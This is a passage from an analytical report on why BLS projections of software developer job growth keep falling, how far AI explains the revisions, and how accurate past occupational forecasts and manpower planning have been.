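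BLS staff knew the offset might exist. Their poster gives reasons to expect AI to hold down employment in computer occupations: it already helps to write, test and document code, and it lets people in other jobs do some programming. According to the poster, AI could also add work, because companies need better computer systems before they can use it, and because AI-written code may be less secure, which would create work for testers and security specialists. The staff expected design-focused occupations to do better than production-focused ones, which fits the gap between developers and programmers.

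The list gives the direction of each change and the reason for it, but not its size. Readers can find the total change in a share from the BLS employment matrix, which gives the number of developers in each industry for the first and last years. But no one outside BLS can tell how much of that change is due to AI.

#### The argument about developers

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain the agency's reasoning for the 2023–33 edition, using information available in June 2024. They call AI's effects on developers highly uncertain. AI is well suited to developers' tasks, they argue, so each developer can produce more. But higher productivity may also make software cheaper and increase demand for it, and they expect companies to need developers to build and maintain AI systems. They conclude that employment is unlikely to fall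 because the need for software is strong. Productivity might still outweigh demand, but they find "no clear evidence to support this conjecture."

The three economists give a reasonable account of the forces involved and are open about the uncertainty, but they don't estimate how much time AI saves a developer or how much more software customers buy when its price falls. Without those two numbers, their argument gives no reason to expect growth of 17.9% rather than 5%. The lack of clear evidence for a decline is also weak support for strong growth. In June 2024 there was little evidence either way about AI's effect over a decade, and BLS chose to follow the past trend.

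The projections for database administrators, who maintain and protect an organisation's data, are a reason for caution about those for developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used much the same argument to reach an optimistic view of both occupations. Machovec and colleagues argued that AI could do many of the administrators' tasks but that strong demand would outweigh this, and BLS projected growth of 8.2%. In the next edition, BLS listed automation and the merging of their tasks into other jobs as reasons for their share of employment to fall. In the latest edition, it projects a decline of 0.1%.

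### Why the projection keeps falling

BLS projected 26% growth in developer jobs for 2022–32 and has lowered the projection in each of the three editions since. The table compares those three editions and also shows growth in all other computer occupations, calculated by subtracting developers from the BLS totals.

| Edition | Developers in first year | Developers in last year | Growth, developers | Growth, other computer occupations | Growth, all jobs |
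|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 17.9% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 15.8% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | 10.2% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

BLS now expects 103,100 fewer developers in 2035 than it had expected for 2033. If employment grew steadily from 2025 to the new 2035 figure, there would be about 1,856,000 developers in 2033, 139,000 fewer than the 2023–33 edition projected.

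#### New base data

The projected final number of workers fell by 103,100 between the 2023–33 and 2025–35 editions because of a lower growth rate, not because new data showed fewer workers at the start. The starting number rose by 25,700, which on its own would have raised the final number by about 30,000, but the lower growth rate reduced it by about 133,000.

New data may still have contributed in another way. Developer employment hardly grew between 2023 and 2024 and rose by only 1.4% the year after. Adding years of slow growth to the historical record flattens the trend that analysts extend from it, whatever the cause.

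#### The wider economy

Slower growth in total employment can't explain the revisions either. BLS projected 2.8% growth in all jobs for 2022–32, according to the Morris County Economic Development Corporation's copy of the BLS article *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32*. The next edition raised this to 4.0%, but projected growth for developers fell from 26% to 17.9%. The two projections moved in opposite directions again in the latest edition.

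Weaker growth in the industries that employ developers is a more plausible explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered projected growth from 6.5% to 5.3% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and from 3.4% to 2.3% in finance and insurance. But it raised projected growth from 7.5% to 8.6% in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes computer systems design, the largest employer of developers.

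These changes seem too small to account for a drop of 5.6 percentage points. Slower growth in finance lowers the figure for developers by about a tenth of a point, and if BLS halved the growth of software publishers, that would lower it by about one point more. For industries to explain the remaining 4.5 points, projected growth in computer systems design would have had to fall from 15.8% to almost nothing, but the same edition raised the projection for the sector that includes it. BLS almost certainly lowered its estimate of how many developers employers will need per hundred staff.

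#### AI

The pattern across occupations suggests that AI is the most likely reason for a lower staffing estimate in the latest edition, though BLS hasn't said so. Between the 2023–33 and 2024–34 editions, BLS reduced projected growth more for other computer occupations than for developers. Between the last two editions, it reduced projected growth by 5.6 percentage points for developers and 1.5 for the others. Developers hold a third of computer jobs but account for two-thirds of the reduction in projected new jobs. A general loss of confidence in the technology industry would have spread the reduction more evenly.

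Even so, BLS may have lowered the figure because it expects less growth in connected devices, or because recent hiring was weak. Its profile of developers still gives only reasons for growth, with AI software first.

AI explains much less of the earlier revisions. The largest of the three, from 26% to 17.9%, came in the edition for which Machovec and colleagues found no clear evidence that productivity would outweigh demand. In the next edition, BLS listed only upward factors for developers. It may have made some allowance for AI that it didn't list, but most of the decline from 26% to 15.8% probably had other causes. Treating the whole fall from 26% to 10.2% as the official estimate of AI's effect therefore overstates that estimate.

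The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made a larger revision before generative AI was in wide use. Its *Software developers and software quality assurance analysts and testers, projected employment levels* compares two successive editions for developers and testers together. The 2019–29 edition projected 1,785,200 jobs in 2029, and the 2020–30 edition projected 2,257,400 in 2030, which is 26% more. BLS had also calculated how lasting effects of the pandemic might change the earlier projection, but its strongest scenario added only 66,000 jobs, compared with 472,200 in the revision. The latest edition projects 2,090,800 jobs in 2035, fewer than the 2020–30 edition projected for 2030.

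### How exactly to read 10.2%

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the projected increase in developer jobs as 174,700, to the nearest hundred. It warns that this precision "does not account for the inherent uncertainty of predicting long-term changes", and adds in a note on its website that projections for individual occupations are subject to error because many factors are unknown. It gives no margin of error, so a reader can't tell from the release whether 5% or 15% would be surprising.

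The advice to look at direction and relative size works well for occupations at the extremes. BLS projects 41.0% more nurse practitioners and 34.4% fewer word processors and typists by 2035, and moderate errors in staffing patterns wouldn't reverse either trend. Developers are closer to the middle. If their share of jobs in 2035 turned out 9.2% lower than BLS expects in every industry, their number wouldn't grow. An industry expected to have 20 developers per hundred staff, for example, would have about 18. That error is about 1% a year over ten years, so a modest rise in productivity would be enough to cause it if BLS hadn't allowed for the rise and extra demand didn't absorb it.

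The ranking of occupations by projected growth has also changed quickly. In the 2024–34 edition, BLS expected employment to grow by 15.8% for developers, 11.0% for industrial engineers and 8.8% for management analysts, who advise companies on how to run better. In the next edition, industrial engineers are ahead at 12.4%, and developers and management analysts are level at 10.1%. A student who chose software over industrial engineering for its faster projected growth would have lost that reason a year later.

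## What went wrong with manpower-requirements planning

In the 1950s, BLS developed its method of deriving job numbers from economic growth, according to *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries* (Hughes, 1994). In the next decade, governments in Europe and elsewhere used the method more ambitiously for manpower-requirements planning, which aimed to calculate how many school and university places their economies would need and then provide them. *The History of Manpower Forecasting in Modelling Labour Market* (Spalletti, 2008) describes the record of this planning in the 1960s as a "virtual failure". A college that sets its computer science intake from a projection of developer jobs is doing the same thing on a small scale.

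### From output targets to school places

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) started the Mediterranean Regional Project in the early 1960s. It covered Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia, and its forecasts ran from 1960 to 1975. The economist Herbert Parnes set out the method in *Forecasting Educational Needs for Economic and Social Development* (1962). Each government was to learn how many graduates it needed at each level of education, how many teachers and buildings it would take to educate them, and what to budget each year.

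For Parnes, a manpower requirement was the workforce a country would need to reach its growth target, not a prediction of what employers would want. *Manpower forecasting and modelling replacement demand* (Willems, 1996) quotes his view that the concept was "more a technological than an economic" one. If the country missed its target, nobody could say the requirement had been wrong, so the method was hard to test.

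Planners began by counting workers by industry, occupation and education. They also estimated the future labour force, which capped the number of workers they could plan for. They then used output to calculate how many school places were needed. The following example uses an invented country with a single industry.

1. Divide the output target by output per worker. The industry now produces $100 million with 10,000 workers, or $10,000 each. The government wants $200 million in 15 years. Planners expect output per worker to rise by 60%, to $16,000, so the industry will need 12,500 workers.
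2. Divide the workers among occupations. Engineers hold 4% of the jobs, so the industry will need 500 of them, compared with 400 today.
3. Convert occupations into education. Today 80% of engineers have a degree, so 400 of the 500 will need one.
4. Subtract the supply. The industry has 320 engineers with degrees, and 120 of them will retire or leave within 15 years. That leaves 200, so the country must produce 200 more.
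5. Work back to enrolments. If a third of students drop out, 300 must start the course over the 15 years, which means 20 places a year.

The calculation assumes a fixed ratio of workers to output, even if employers find new ways to produce, and a fixed mix of education in each occupation. Parnes admitted that this treats the present mix as the best one, which it generally isn't. The calculation also leaves out pay, so it can't account for a shortage of engineers raising their wages, or for higher wages leading a firm to use technicians instead.

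An error in an early step of the calculation grows in later steps. Suppose output per worker doubles to $20,000, growing 4.7% a year instead of the 3.2% the planners expected. The industry then needs 10,000 workers, including 400 engineers, 320 of them graduates. Since 200 graduates are still in their jobs, the country has to produce only 120 more. The workforce is a fifth smaller than planned, but the need for new graduates has fallen by two-fifths, and 12 places a year would have been enough.

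### How far the forecasts missed

Ahamad and Blaug's *The Practice of Manpower Forecasting* (1973) examined ten forecasting studies from Canada, the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, India, Nigeria and Thailand. Wilson's *Forecasting skill requirements at national and company levels* (2001) points out that many early forecasts were too loosely specified to test statistically. Where researchers could test them, they often found large errors for individual occupations, and the errors tended to grow with the forecast horizon.

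Hughes later collected results from four countries, drawing partly on Ahamad and Blaug's book. The table shows a selection. The average error ignores direction, so one forecast 20% too high and another 20% too low have an average error of 20%. A dash means Hughes gives no figure.

| Country and period | Years ahead | Occupations | Average error | Share of forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
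| United States, 1960–75 | 15 | 76 | 21% | 29% |
| United States, 1960–75 | 15 | 9 | 6% | 89% |
| Canada, 1961–71 | 10 | 12 | 10% | 58% |
| Canada, 1967–75 | 8 | 12 | 12% | 42% |
| Canada, 1986–92 | 6 | 79 | 12% | 35% |
| France, 1966–70 | 4 | 105 | 10% | – |
| France, 1966–70 | 4 | 16 | 6% | 94% |
| Netherlands, 1987–92 | 5 | 73 | 23% | – |

Forecasters often treat an average error below 10% as acceptable. The American and French forecasts for broad groups met that standard, but none of the detailed forecasts did. A longer horizon did not always mean a larger error, since the Dutch five-year forecast did slightly worse than the American fifteen-year one. Hughes attributes about half of the increase in error to the larger number of occupations.

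Broad groups are easier to forecast because errors within them cancel out. If a forecaster expects too many electricians and too few plumbers, the total for skilled trades may still be right. That total doesn't help a training college, which has to train people as electricians or plumbers. Manpower planning therefore needed accurate numbers for individual occupations, where forecasts were least reliable.

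The errors in the table are in forecasts of the number of people in each occupation. Planning school places took several more steps, each with its own errors. The American results for 1960–75 also leave out more than half of the original 162 occupations, because a change in classification made them impossible to compare. Nobody knows whether the forecasts for those occupations were more or less accurate.

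#### The weakest assumption

Errors in forecasting productivity can make the totals badly wrong, as the example of the engineers shows, and so can errors in forecasting the economy as a whole. Hughes writes that the oil crisis of the early 1970s made the French and West German projections inaccurate because forecasters had greatly underestimated how much the structure of both economies would change.

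But Willems considers the conversion of occupations into education the weakest part of the early models. Robinson Hollister, who evaluated the Mediterranean project for the OECD in 1967, separated three reasons why a country's educational requirements might change: the workforce may grow, the mix of occupations may shift, or the education of people in the same occupation may change. He concluded that the third seemed to matter most, and planners commonly held it fixed. In the example, if every engineer needed a degree, the country would have to produce 300 new graduates instead of 200.

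Hollister's finding also raised a doubt about what the planners were measuring. If a bank starts hiring graduates as clerks because so many apply, planners who look at its staff will conclude that clerks need degrees and ask for still more graduates. They would be right to ask if the clerks' work had become harder. The employment statistics look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the economy needed more education or merely absorbed the graduates that universities produced.

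Willems also describes what became known as the paradox of manpower planning. Education takes so long to change that planners need forecasts many years ahead, but forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens, and a better formula would not remove that conflict.

### What employers do when pay changes

Economists' main objection was that employers can replace one kind of worker with another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two kinds of worker changes when their relative pay changes by 1%. Fixed ratios imply an elasticity of zero. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 1 and that a firm employs 100 engineers and 100 technicians. If engineers' pay rises by 10% relative to technicians' pay, the firm will move towards 95 engineers and 105 technicians. A forecast shortage of five engineers would then disappear without the country training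 anyone.

The planners thought the evidence showed that employers could not easily substitute one kind of worker for another. Hughes cites a survey of manufacturing in developing countries in which estimates of the elasticity of substitution ranged from 0 to 2, with an average of 0.95, and concludes that the scope for replacing one skill with another is rather limited. That reading is generous, because 0.95 is a long way from zero, and the estimates concern substitution between factors of production in general, such as labour and machinery, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers and technicians. Hughes has a better argument in studies of individual factories, which found that managers had fewer practical choices than the statistics implied.

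He also cites work from 1977 by Richard Freeman, the Harvard economist who later co-wrote the study of changes within occupations. Freeman showed that the accuracy of the planners' method depends on more than how easily employers can replace engineers. Employers have a reason to replace engineers only if engineers become relatively expensive. If a rise in demand quickly brings in enough new engineers, their pay hardly changes, and fixed ratios may work reasonably well. The method's accuracy therefore also depends heavily on how students respond to demand.

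### Students who follow today's wages

The cobweb model describes what happens when students choose a degree based on current pay. It is named after the zigzag line that the results form on a supply and demand diagram.

Suppose 10,000 engineers graduate each year, and employers want to hire exactly that many at a starting salary of $60,000. Every extra 1,000 graduates lowers the starting salary by $4,000. Every extra $1,000 of salary attracts 200 more students, who graduate four years later. Then a boom raises the starting salary to $70,000 for one year.

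| Year | New graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (boom) | 10,000 | $70,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | $52,000 |
| 8 | 8,400 | $66,400 |
| 12 | 11,280 | $54,880 |

The students who enrol during the boom graduate together into a market that has returned to normal, and their numbers push the salary down to $52,000. The lower salary discourages the next group, so engineers are scarce and well paid again in year 8. Employers' demand has been steady since the boom ended, so the swings come entirely from the four-year delay. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before. If an extra $1,000 attracted 300 students instead of 200, each swing would be 20% larger than the last. A forecaster who extended the trend from any one of these years would get the direction wrong.

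Freeman fitted a model of this kind to the American market in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). He found that more students entered engineering when starting salaries were high, and that large graduating classes later held salaries down. In Britain, government and industry worried about a shortage of engineers throughout the 1960s, but *Shortage or Surplus of Engineers* (1973) describes how, within about two years, the worry had shifted to a surplus, which some people expected to be temporary. The British case shows how quickly the diagnosis could change, but it isn't evidence that students' choices caused the change.

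Ryoo and Rosen replied in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that students look ahead. They found that decisions to study engineering responded strongly to career prospects, and they attributed the profession's ups and downs mainly to changes in demand, including those caused by public spending on research and defence. In the example, students who knew that the boom would last only a year would ignore it, and 10,000 would graduate in year 4, earning the usual $60,000. If they knew that employers would permanently pay $10,000 more for any given number of engineers, about 11,100 would graduate, earning about $65,600, and no glut would follow.

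Both explanations predict that enrolment rises with pay, and they are hard to tell apart in the data because high starting pay and good career prospects usually come together. But a regular cobweb cycle would offer an easy profit to anyone who enrolled when pay was low, and generations of students and their parents are unlikely to have all missed it. Ryoo and Rosen's account is therefore more convincing, at least as a description of normal times.

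Foresight helps students less when something new happens. A student who chose engineering in 1987 after careful thought could still have graduated into the defence cuts that followed the Cold War. Whether students look ahead or react to current conditions also affects how to interpret a fall in computer science enrolment. Those who enrol now may find that graduates are scarce in 2030 if the fall is merely a reaction to a bad year for recruitment, but not if students have correctly judged that AI will reduce demand for developers.

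### The shortage of scientists that did not come

In the late 1980s, analysts at the US National Science Foundation warned of a shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers over roughly the next two decades. They expected fewer science and engineering degrees because the number of Americans in their early twenties was falling. They added up the yearly differences between the expected number of degrees and the mid-1980s level, and called the total a shortfall.

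That forecast dealt almost entirely with supply. The analysts did not estimate how many scientists employers would want to hire, and they made no allowance for pay. Parnes's method was crude, but it at least derived the number of workers from what the economy was supposed to produce.

In the early 1990s, the economy went into recession, defence spending fell, and many new PhDs in physics and mathematics struggled to find permanent research posts. At a 1992 hearing of a House of Representatives subcommittee, critics attacked the forecast and its methods. By then, some students had spent years on a doctorate while hearing repeatedly that the country would be short of scientists. Asking how the forecaster estimated demand would have exposed the problem with this forecast, and anyone who sees a forecast of a large shortage of AI specialists can ask the same question.

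### The planners' defence

Forecasters did not accept that markets would match workers to jobs well enough without forecasts. Wilson reports that they pointed to persistent skill shortages and long delays in training. European business surveys gave them some support. Hughes describes an index of recruitment difficulties in the European Community that rose from 2.0 in 1982 to 9.0 in 1990, although about 12.5 million people were still unemployed. Labour markets were evidently slow to match people to jobs. But an employer may also report a shortage because it doesn't want to pay more, and the survey results can't show that a forecast would have helped.

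A stronger argument for forecasting was that some jobs take a long time to train for. The economist Claudio de Moura Castro accepted in 1991 that there was little reason to guess the demand for plumbers or welders ten years ahead, because their training is short. But he argued that a nuclear engineer takes ten years to train, and that a country must first create the courses, so it will be too late if it waits until nuclear engineers' salaries rise sharply. By this standard, a four-year computer science degree falls in between, and a short course in a particular coding tool hardly needs a long-term forecast.

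Forecasters also argued that their errors were no worse than those in other economic forecasts. Hughes compares them with forecasts of the whole economy, whose record he calls very mixed. The comparison is fair, but it is little comfort to people who rely on job forecasts. A central bank that relied on a poor growth forecast can change interest rates at its next meeting, but a student who chose a degree because of a poor job forecast can't exchange it after graduating.

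Some critics wanted to abandon such forecasts. In a 1992 World Bank paper, *Manpower planning in a market economy with labor market signals*, Van Adams, Middleton and Ziderman proposed that planners instead monitor changes in wages and employment and evaluate training programmes. With this monitoring, planners would have detected the surplus of scientists sooner than the National Science Foundation did. But students in the cobweb model also follow current wages, so a ministry that opened engineering courses whenever engineers' pay rose could make the swings larger, unless the courses were short.

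By the 2000s, defenders of forecasting were making a more modest case. *Employment Outlooks* (Neugart et al., 2002) rejects old-fashioned manpower planning but argues that sufficiently detailed forecasts help people make better-informed decisions about training. On this view, a forecast is one piece of evidence among several and does not by itself determine decisions such as whether to build a university.

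### What later systems changed and what they kept

The purpose of forecasting changed most. France's national plan for 1976–80 omitted comparisons of supply and demand by occupation, and the next plan omitted occupational projections entirely. Dutch forecasters began to rate an occupation's prospects as "poor", "moderate", "reasonable" or "good", which was about as precise as their 23% average error allowed. Many forecasters added estimates of how many workers would need replacing and used surveys and interviews alongside their models.

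Hughes found that forecast periods had lengthened in nearly every country he could compare, even though forecasters had argued for concentrating on the medium term after the disappointments of the 1960s and 1970s. France's period went from three years to eight, Britain's from four to ten, and West Germany's from seven to 23. Most countries also forecast more occupations than before, with Canada going from 13 to 497. Forecasters were giving users the longer and more detailed forecasts they wanted, although both length and detail make a forecast less reliable.

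The central calculation also survived. Most of the systems Hughes reviewed still relied on staffing patterns adjusted by expert judgement, as BLS does today. By 2001, economists knew how to build substitution between workers into such models, but Wilson writes that few forecasters did so. The British system estimated the supply of and demand for qualified workers in two separate models, and Hughes notes that neither model brought the two back into balance.

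Dutch forecasters went furthest in trying to replace fixed ratios, using regression equations that let economic conditions change the mix of occupations. When researchers compared the forecasts with what happened between 1987 and 1994, they found that the forecasts also needed a simple time trend. The next edition relied more on recent trends than earlier ones had.

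## Measuring how wrong past projections were

After a projection period ends, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares its projections with actual employment. In April 2026 it published results for 2014–24. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, BLS correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline in 86% of cases. A forecaster who knew nothing about occupations could have come close to that rate, so to judge the record fairly, we also need to know how large the errors were and whether a simple rule would have done as well.

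### Getting the direction right

A direction score is the share of occupations that grew or shrank as the forecaster projected. Scoring well is easy in a growing economy. BLS sorts occupations into 22 major groups, such as management or construction, and 18 of them grew between 2014 and 2024. A forecaster who projected growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time (18 ÷ 22).

BLS projected declines in two of the 22 groups, and four declined. Those numbers would give it a score of 73%, 82% or 91%, but not 86%, so its published figure may cover a slightly different set of groups. At best, BLS got two more groups right than it would have by predicting growth in every group. In *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the American radio programme *The Indicator from Planet Money*, a BLS economist gave a lower score for the latest evaluation, almost 70%, which may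 be the result for individual occupations.

*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) compared evaluations going back to the 1960s. Rosenthal, who ran the BLS projections office, found that BLS had always projected the right direction for major groups, but called this "no major feat". BLS had projected growth for every group except agriculture, which was the only one that did not grow.

Individual occupations are harder to project. BLS could check its 1984–95 projections for 348 of them, and it got the direction right for 72%. Predicting growth for every occupation would have been right for 66%, since 231 of the 348 grew. BLS was much worse at identifying declines. It had projected a decline for only 37 of the 117 occupations that shrank. Of the 295 occupations it expected to grow, 80 (27%) shrank.

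That last figure is the most useful for judging a projection of growth for software developers, though it may be too pessimistic. Some of the 80 occupations may appear to have shrunk only because the survey's categories changed. BLS also seems to have become more willing to project declines. Rosenthal reports that it projected declines for 125 occupations in its 1996–2006 edition, about three times as many as in 1984–95.

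### The size of the error

The usual measure of size is the absolute percentage error:

error = |projected employment − actual employment| ÷ actual employment × 100

The vertical bars mean that the error is positive whether the projection was too high or too low. If BLS projects 11,000 workers and there turn out to be 10,000, the error is 10%. But the count of 10,000 comes from a survey and could be wrong too. Rosenthal points out that if the survey has a 10% margin of error, the true number could be between 9,000 and 11,000, so the projection might have been exactly right.

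A projection that gets the direction of change right can have a larger error than one that gets it wrong. Suppose BLS projects that an occupation will grow from 100,000 workers to 105,000. If it shrinks to 95,000 instead, the direction is wrong, but the error is only 10.5% of actual employment. If it doubles to 200,000, the direction is right, but the error is 47.5%.

An error in growth also looks much larger than the same error in the number of jobs. For 2014–24, BLS projected average growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was 12.9%, about twice as much. For every 100 jobs in 2014, BLS expected 106.5 in 2024 and there were 112.9, so its projected total was less than 6% too low. Both measures of the error are accurate, but the error in growth matters more to a student, who is looking for one of the new jobs.

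BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries after the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic. In the 2008–18 edition, BLS instead overestimated growth, projecting 10.1% and later finding that employment had grown by 6.7%. It made those projections during the recession, and the recovery took unusually long. Because the errors go in both directions, users can't correct the projections by always adding or subtracting a few points.

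#### Errors from 1960 to 1995

The table shows the results that Rosenthal collected for individual occupations. The last column covers only the largest occupations, those with more than 500,000 or 600,000 workers, depending on the edition.

| Edition | Occupations evaluated | Right direction | Average error | Average error, largest occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 of 162 | 84% | 20.8% | 11.2% |
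| 1970–80 | 64 of 160 | 78% | 22.4% | 10.1% |
| 1980–90 | 132 of 687 | 81% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| 1984–95 | 348 of 500 | 72% | 24.0% | 12.2% |

Accuracy didn't improve over the period, even though BLS had better data and more elaborate models by the end. Errors were much larger for small occupations. In the first two editions, they averaged about 30% for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers.

With 1.7 million workers, software developers belong in the last column for large occupations, where the average error is about 12%. If their number didn't grow by 2035, the BLS projection would be 10.2% too high, slightly less than the average error. A 12% error would mean that employment falls by about 2% if the projection is too high, or grows by about 25% if it is too low.

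BLS's past errors suggest a wide margin of error around its projection of 10.2% growth. Those errors have gone in both directions, so these calculations don't make zero growth the most likely outcome.

### Beating a rule that assumes nothing changes

Forecasters often compare their results with a naive model, a simple rule that anyone could apply without studying the subject. BLS uses the rule that every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. It then adds up the errors in the shares:

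summed share error = Σ |projected share − actual share|

The measure uses shares, so it leaves out errors in the projected growth of total employment, such as the one BLS made for 2014–24. The table below applies the measure to an invented economy with three kinds of worker.

| | Share at the start | Projected share | Actual share | Forecaster's error | Naive model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
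| Clerks | 40% | 37% | 30% | 7 | 10 |
| Developers | 10% | 12% | 16% | 4 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 50% | 51% | 54% | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | | 14 | 20 |

The forecaster's error is 30% smaller than the naive model's. The error counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation given too many jobs and once in the one given too few, so an error of 14 means that the forecaster put 7% of all jobs in the wrong occupation.

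#### The results for 2008–18 and 2014–24

The next table gives the errors that BLS published for both decades. The last column is calculated from them.

| | BLS error | Naive model's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupations, 2008–18 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% |
| Detailed occupations, 2014–24 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |
| Major groups, 2008–18 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 14% |
| Major groups, 2014–24 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 17% |
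| Computer and mathematical group, 2008–18 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 12% |
| Computer and mathematical group, 2014–24 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 27% |

For detailed occupations, BLS's 2014–24 projections did only 7% better than a naive model that requires no expertise. They put 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with 10.6% for the naive model. In an economy of about 170 million jobs, the difference is about 1.3 million jobs, which is a useful gain but smaller than one might expect from a method with so many steps. The naive model was more accurate for 345 of the 820 occupations.

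BLS also checked how often it had correctly projected which occupations would grow faster than the overall economy. For 2008–18 it was right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. This is a poor result for an agency that advises readers to rely on the relative size of its figures. But the test is fairly strict, because many occupations grow at close to the average rate and a small error can put them on the wrong side of it.

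The result for the computer group is better than most. The group's share of all jobs rose by 0.62 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, so the naive model missed by that amount. BLS missed by 0.45 points, or roughly 770,000 jobs. It seems to have expected the share to rise by 0.17 points, about a quarter of the actual rise.

A projection can also be accurate for the group but wrong for the occupations in it, because opposite errors for programmers and developers, like those of 2012, largely cancel out in the total.

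### A tougher rival

Three of the 22 major groups accounted for nearly nine-tenths of BLS's net improvement over the naive model in 2014–24. BLS had an error of 0.04 against the naive model's 0.55 for healthcare practitioners, such as nurses and doctors, 0.29 against 0.84 for production workers, and 1.44 against 2.07 for office staff. Healthcare had been gaining jobs for decades, and factories and offices had been losing them, so a forecaster could have done well in all three by assuming that these trends would continue.

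That makes continued trends a better naive model than constant shares. BLS used such a model in *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015), assuming that each measure would keep growing as it had over the previous decade. BLS's own projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010 were more accurate than this model for most measures. The measures covered things such as the labour force and industries, but BLS left out occupations because their classification had changed.

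In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, Bishop and Carter (1991) compared the projections BLS published in 1981 with two simple rules. One rule took the rate at which each major occupational group's share of jobs had changed from 1972 to 1980 and extended it to 1989. The other assumed that every group would grow at the same rate. Compared with actual growth, the BLS projections missed by an average of 13.3 percentage points, the equal-growth rule by 13.6 and the trend rule by 6.5.

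On those numbers, BLS would have halved its error by extending the trends. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLS, because its projections started from 1978 data and had to cover a longer period. Over that period, its average error was 13.2 points, 37% lower than the 20.9 for equal growth. The trend rule's error also depends on the years chosen. When Bishop and Carter adjusted the trends for recessions, which should have improved them, the error rose to 8.4, still well below the BLS figure.

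They convincingly explained the poor result. BLS had recently switched to a new survey of employers and had no reliable trends from it yet, so in 1981 the agency assumed that most staffing patterns would stay the same. In the 1960s it had extended trends from two censuses, and its projections for 1966–75 missed by only 4.4 points, 59% less than projections that assumed equal growth.

#### Did BLS underestimate skilled work?

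Bishop and Carter also found that BLS had underestimated how much employment growth would come from professional, technical and managerial jobs. BLS projected that these jobs would account for 28% of growth from 1978 to 1990, but they accounted for 52% of growth from 1978 to 1989. Anyone who had used the projections to decide how many university places to create would have created too few.

BLS disputed a similar criticism of its 1984–95 projections. The critics had measured growth with the household survey instead of the employer survey that BLS uses for its projections. The skilled jobs made up 58.3% of growth in the household data but 38.5% in the employer data, close to the 35.5% that BLS had projected. Much of the apparent bias in that edition therefore came from comparing two surveys. The choice of survey doesn't explain the error for managers in the 1980s, however. Their number grew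 by more than 50% in both surveys, while BLS had projected 20%.

### Good rankings and timid numbers

The evidence most favourable to the projections comes from the economist Maxim Massenkoff, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic. He compared the job outlooks that BLS published in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook* from the 1940s to the 1990s with what later happened to those jobs. The Indicator from Planet Money reported that the third of jobs with the best projected growth grew by 57% over two decades (about 2.3% a year), while the third with the worst grew by 12% (about 0.6% a year).

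The study covers a much longer period than any single BLS evaluation and addresses a question close to the one students ask. However, Rosenthal writes that BLS published no numbers for detailed occupations until 1966 and described their prospects in phrases such as "continued rapid growth is expected". Good results for those years show that BLS analysts had sound judgement, but they don't test the accuracy of calculated percentages like those BLS publishes today.

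Massenkoff also found that existing trends explained much of the handbook's success, because jobs that had been growing quickly usually kept doing so. When he compared the two directly, the handbook was slightly more accurate than the trends, and he would still choose it if he could have only one source. But a later Anthropic report, which Massenkoff co-wrote, concluded that official forecasts "have added little predictive value" beyond extending past trends in a straight line.

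Heppner's review of BLS projections was less favourable. He found that BLS often predicted the right direction of change but underestimated shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. He rated its healthcare projections as accurate and its record on technological change as the weakest, citing data scientists as one example.

#### How both findings can be true

Massenkoff measured whether BLS put jobs in roughly the right order, and Heppner measured whether it expected enough change. The forecaster in the invented economy got the order exactly right, with developers gaining the most relative to their number, everyone else gaining a little, and clerks losing. But the shares moved by 20 points in total, and the forecaster had expected only 6. A student who followed that forecast would have chosen well, but a college that used it to decide how many developers to train would have trained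 far too few.

Real projections also stay too close to the average. For 1988–2000, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected six very large occupations, including cashiers, truck drivers and janitors, to grow "about as fast as average". BLS later found that only two did. One grew more slowly, two grew faster and one, cashiers, grew much faster.

The instructions BLS gave its analysts were part of the cause. For the 1984–95 edition, a "significant" change in an occupation's share of an industry's jobs meant 10% to 20%. BLS later recognised that its projections were too cautious and raised the figure to 35% for the 1994–2005 edition. Staff were also reluctant to project big changes in staffing patterns, which, according to Bishop and Carter, they thought of as "going out on a limb."

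Projecting too little change can't be the only problem, however. The naive model's error for detailed occupations in 2014–24 means that shares moved by 21.1 points in total. If Heppner's factor holds for that decade, BLS projected between 7 and 10.5 points of movement. If all of that movement had been in the right direction and none of it too large, the BLS error would have been between 10.6 and 14.1, but it was 19.6. Much of the change BLS projected must therefore have been in the wrong occupations, unless revisions to the data distort the result. Doubling every projected change would have made those mistakes larger too.

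### What an average leaves out

These scores average the results for hundreds of occupations, so none of them is the probability that the projection for software developers is right. In most of those occupations, technology changed the work slowly. Massenkoff said trends had been such a good guide because, historically, changes in employment "have just unfolded slowly". If AI is changing programming much faster, developers belong to a small and unusual group whose results hardly affect the average.

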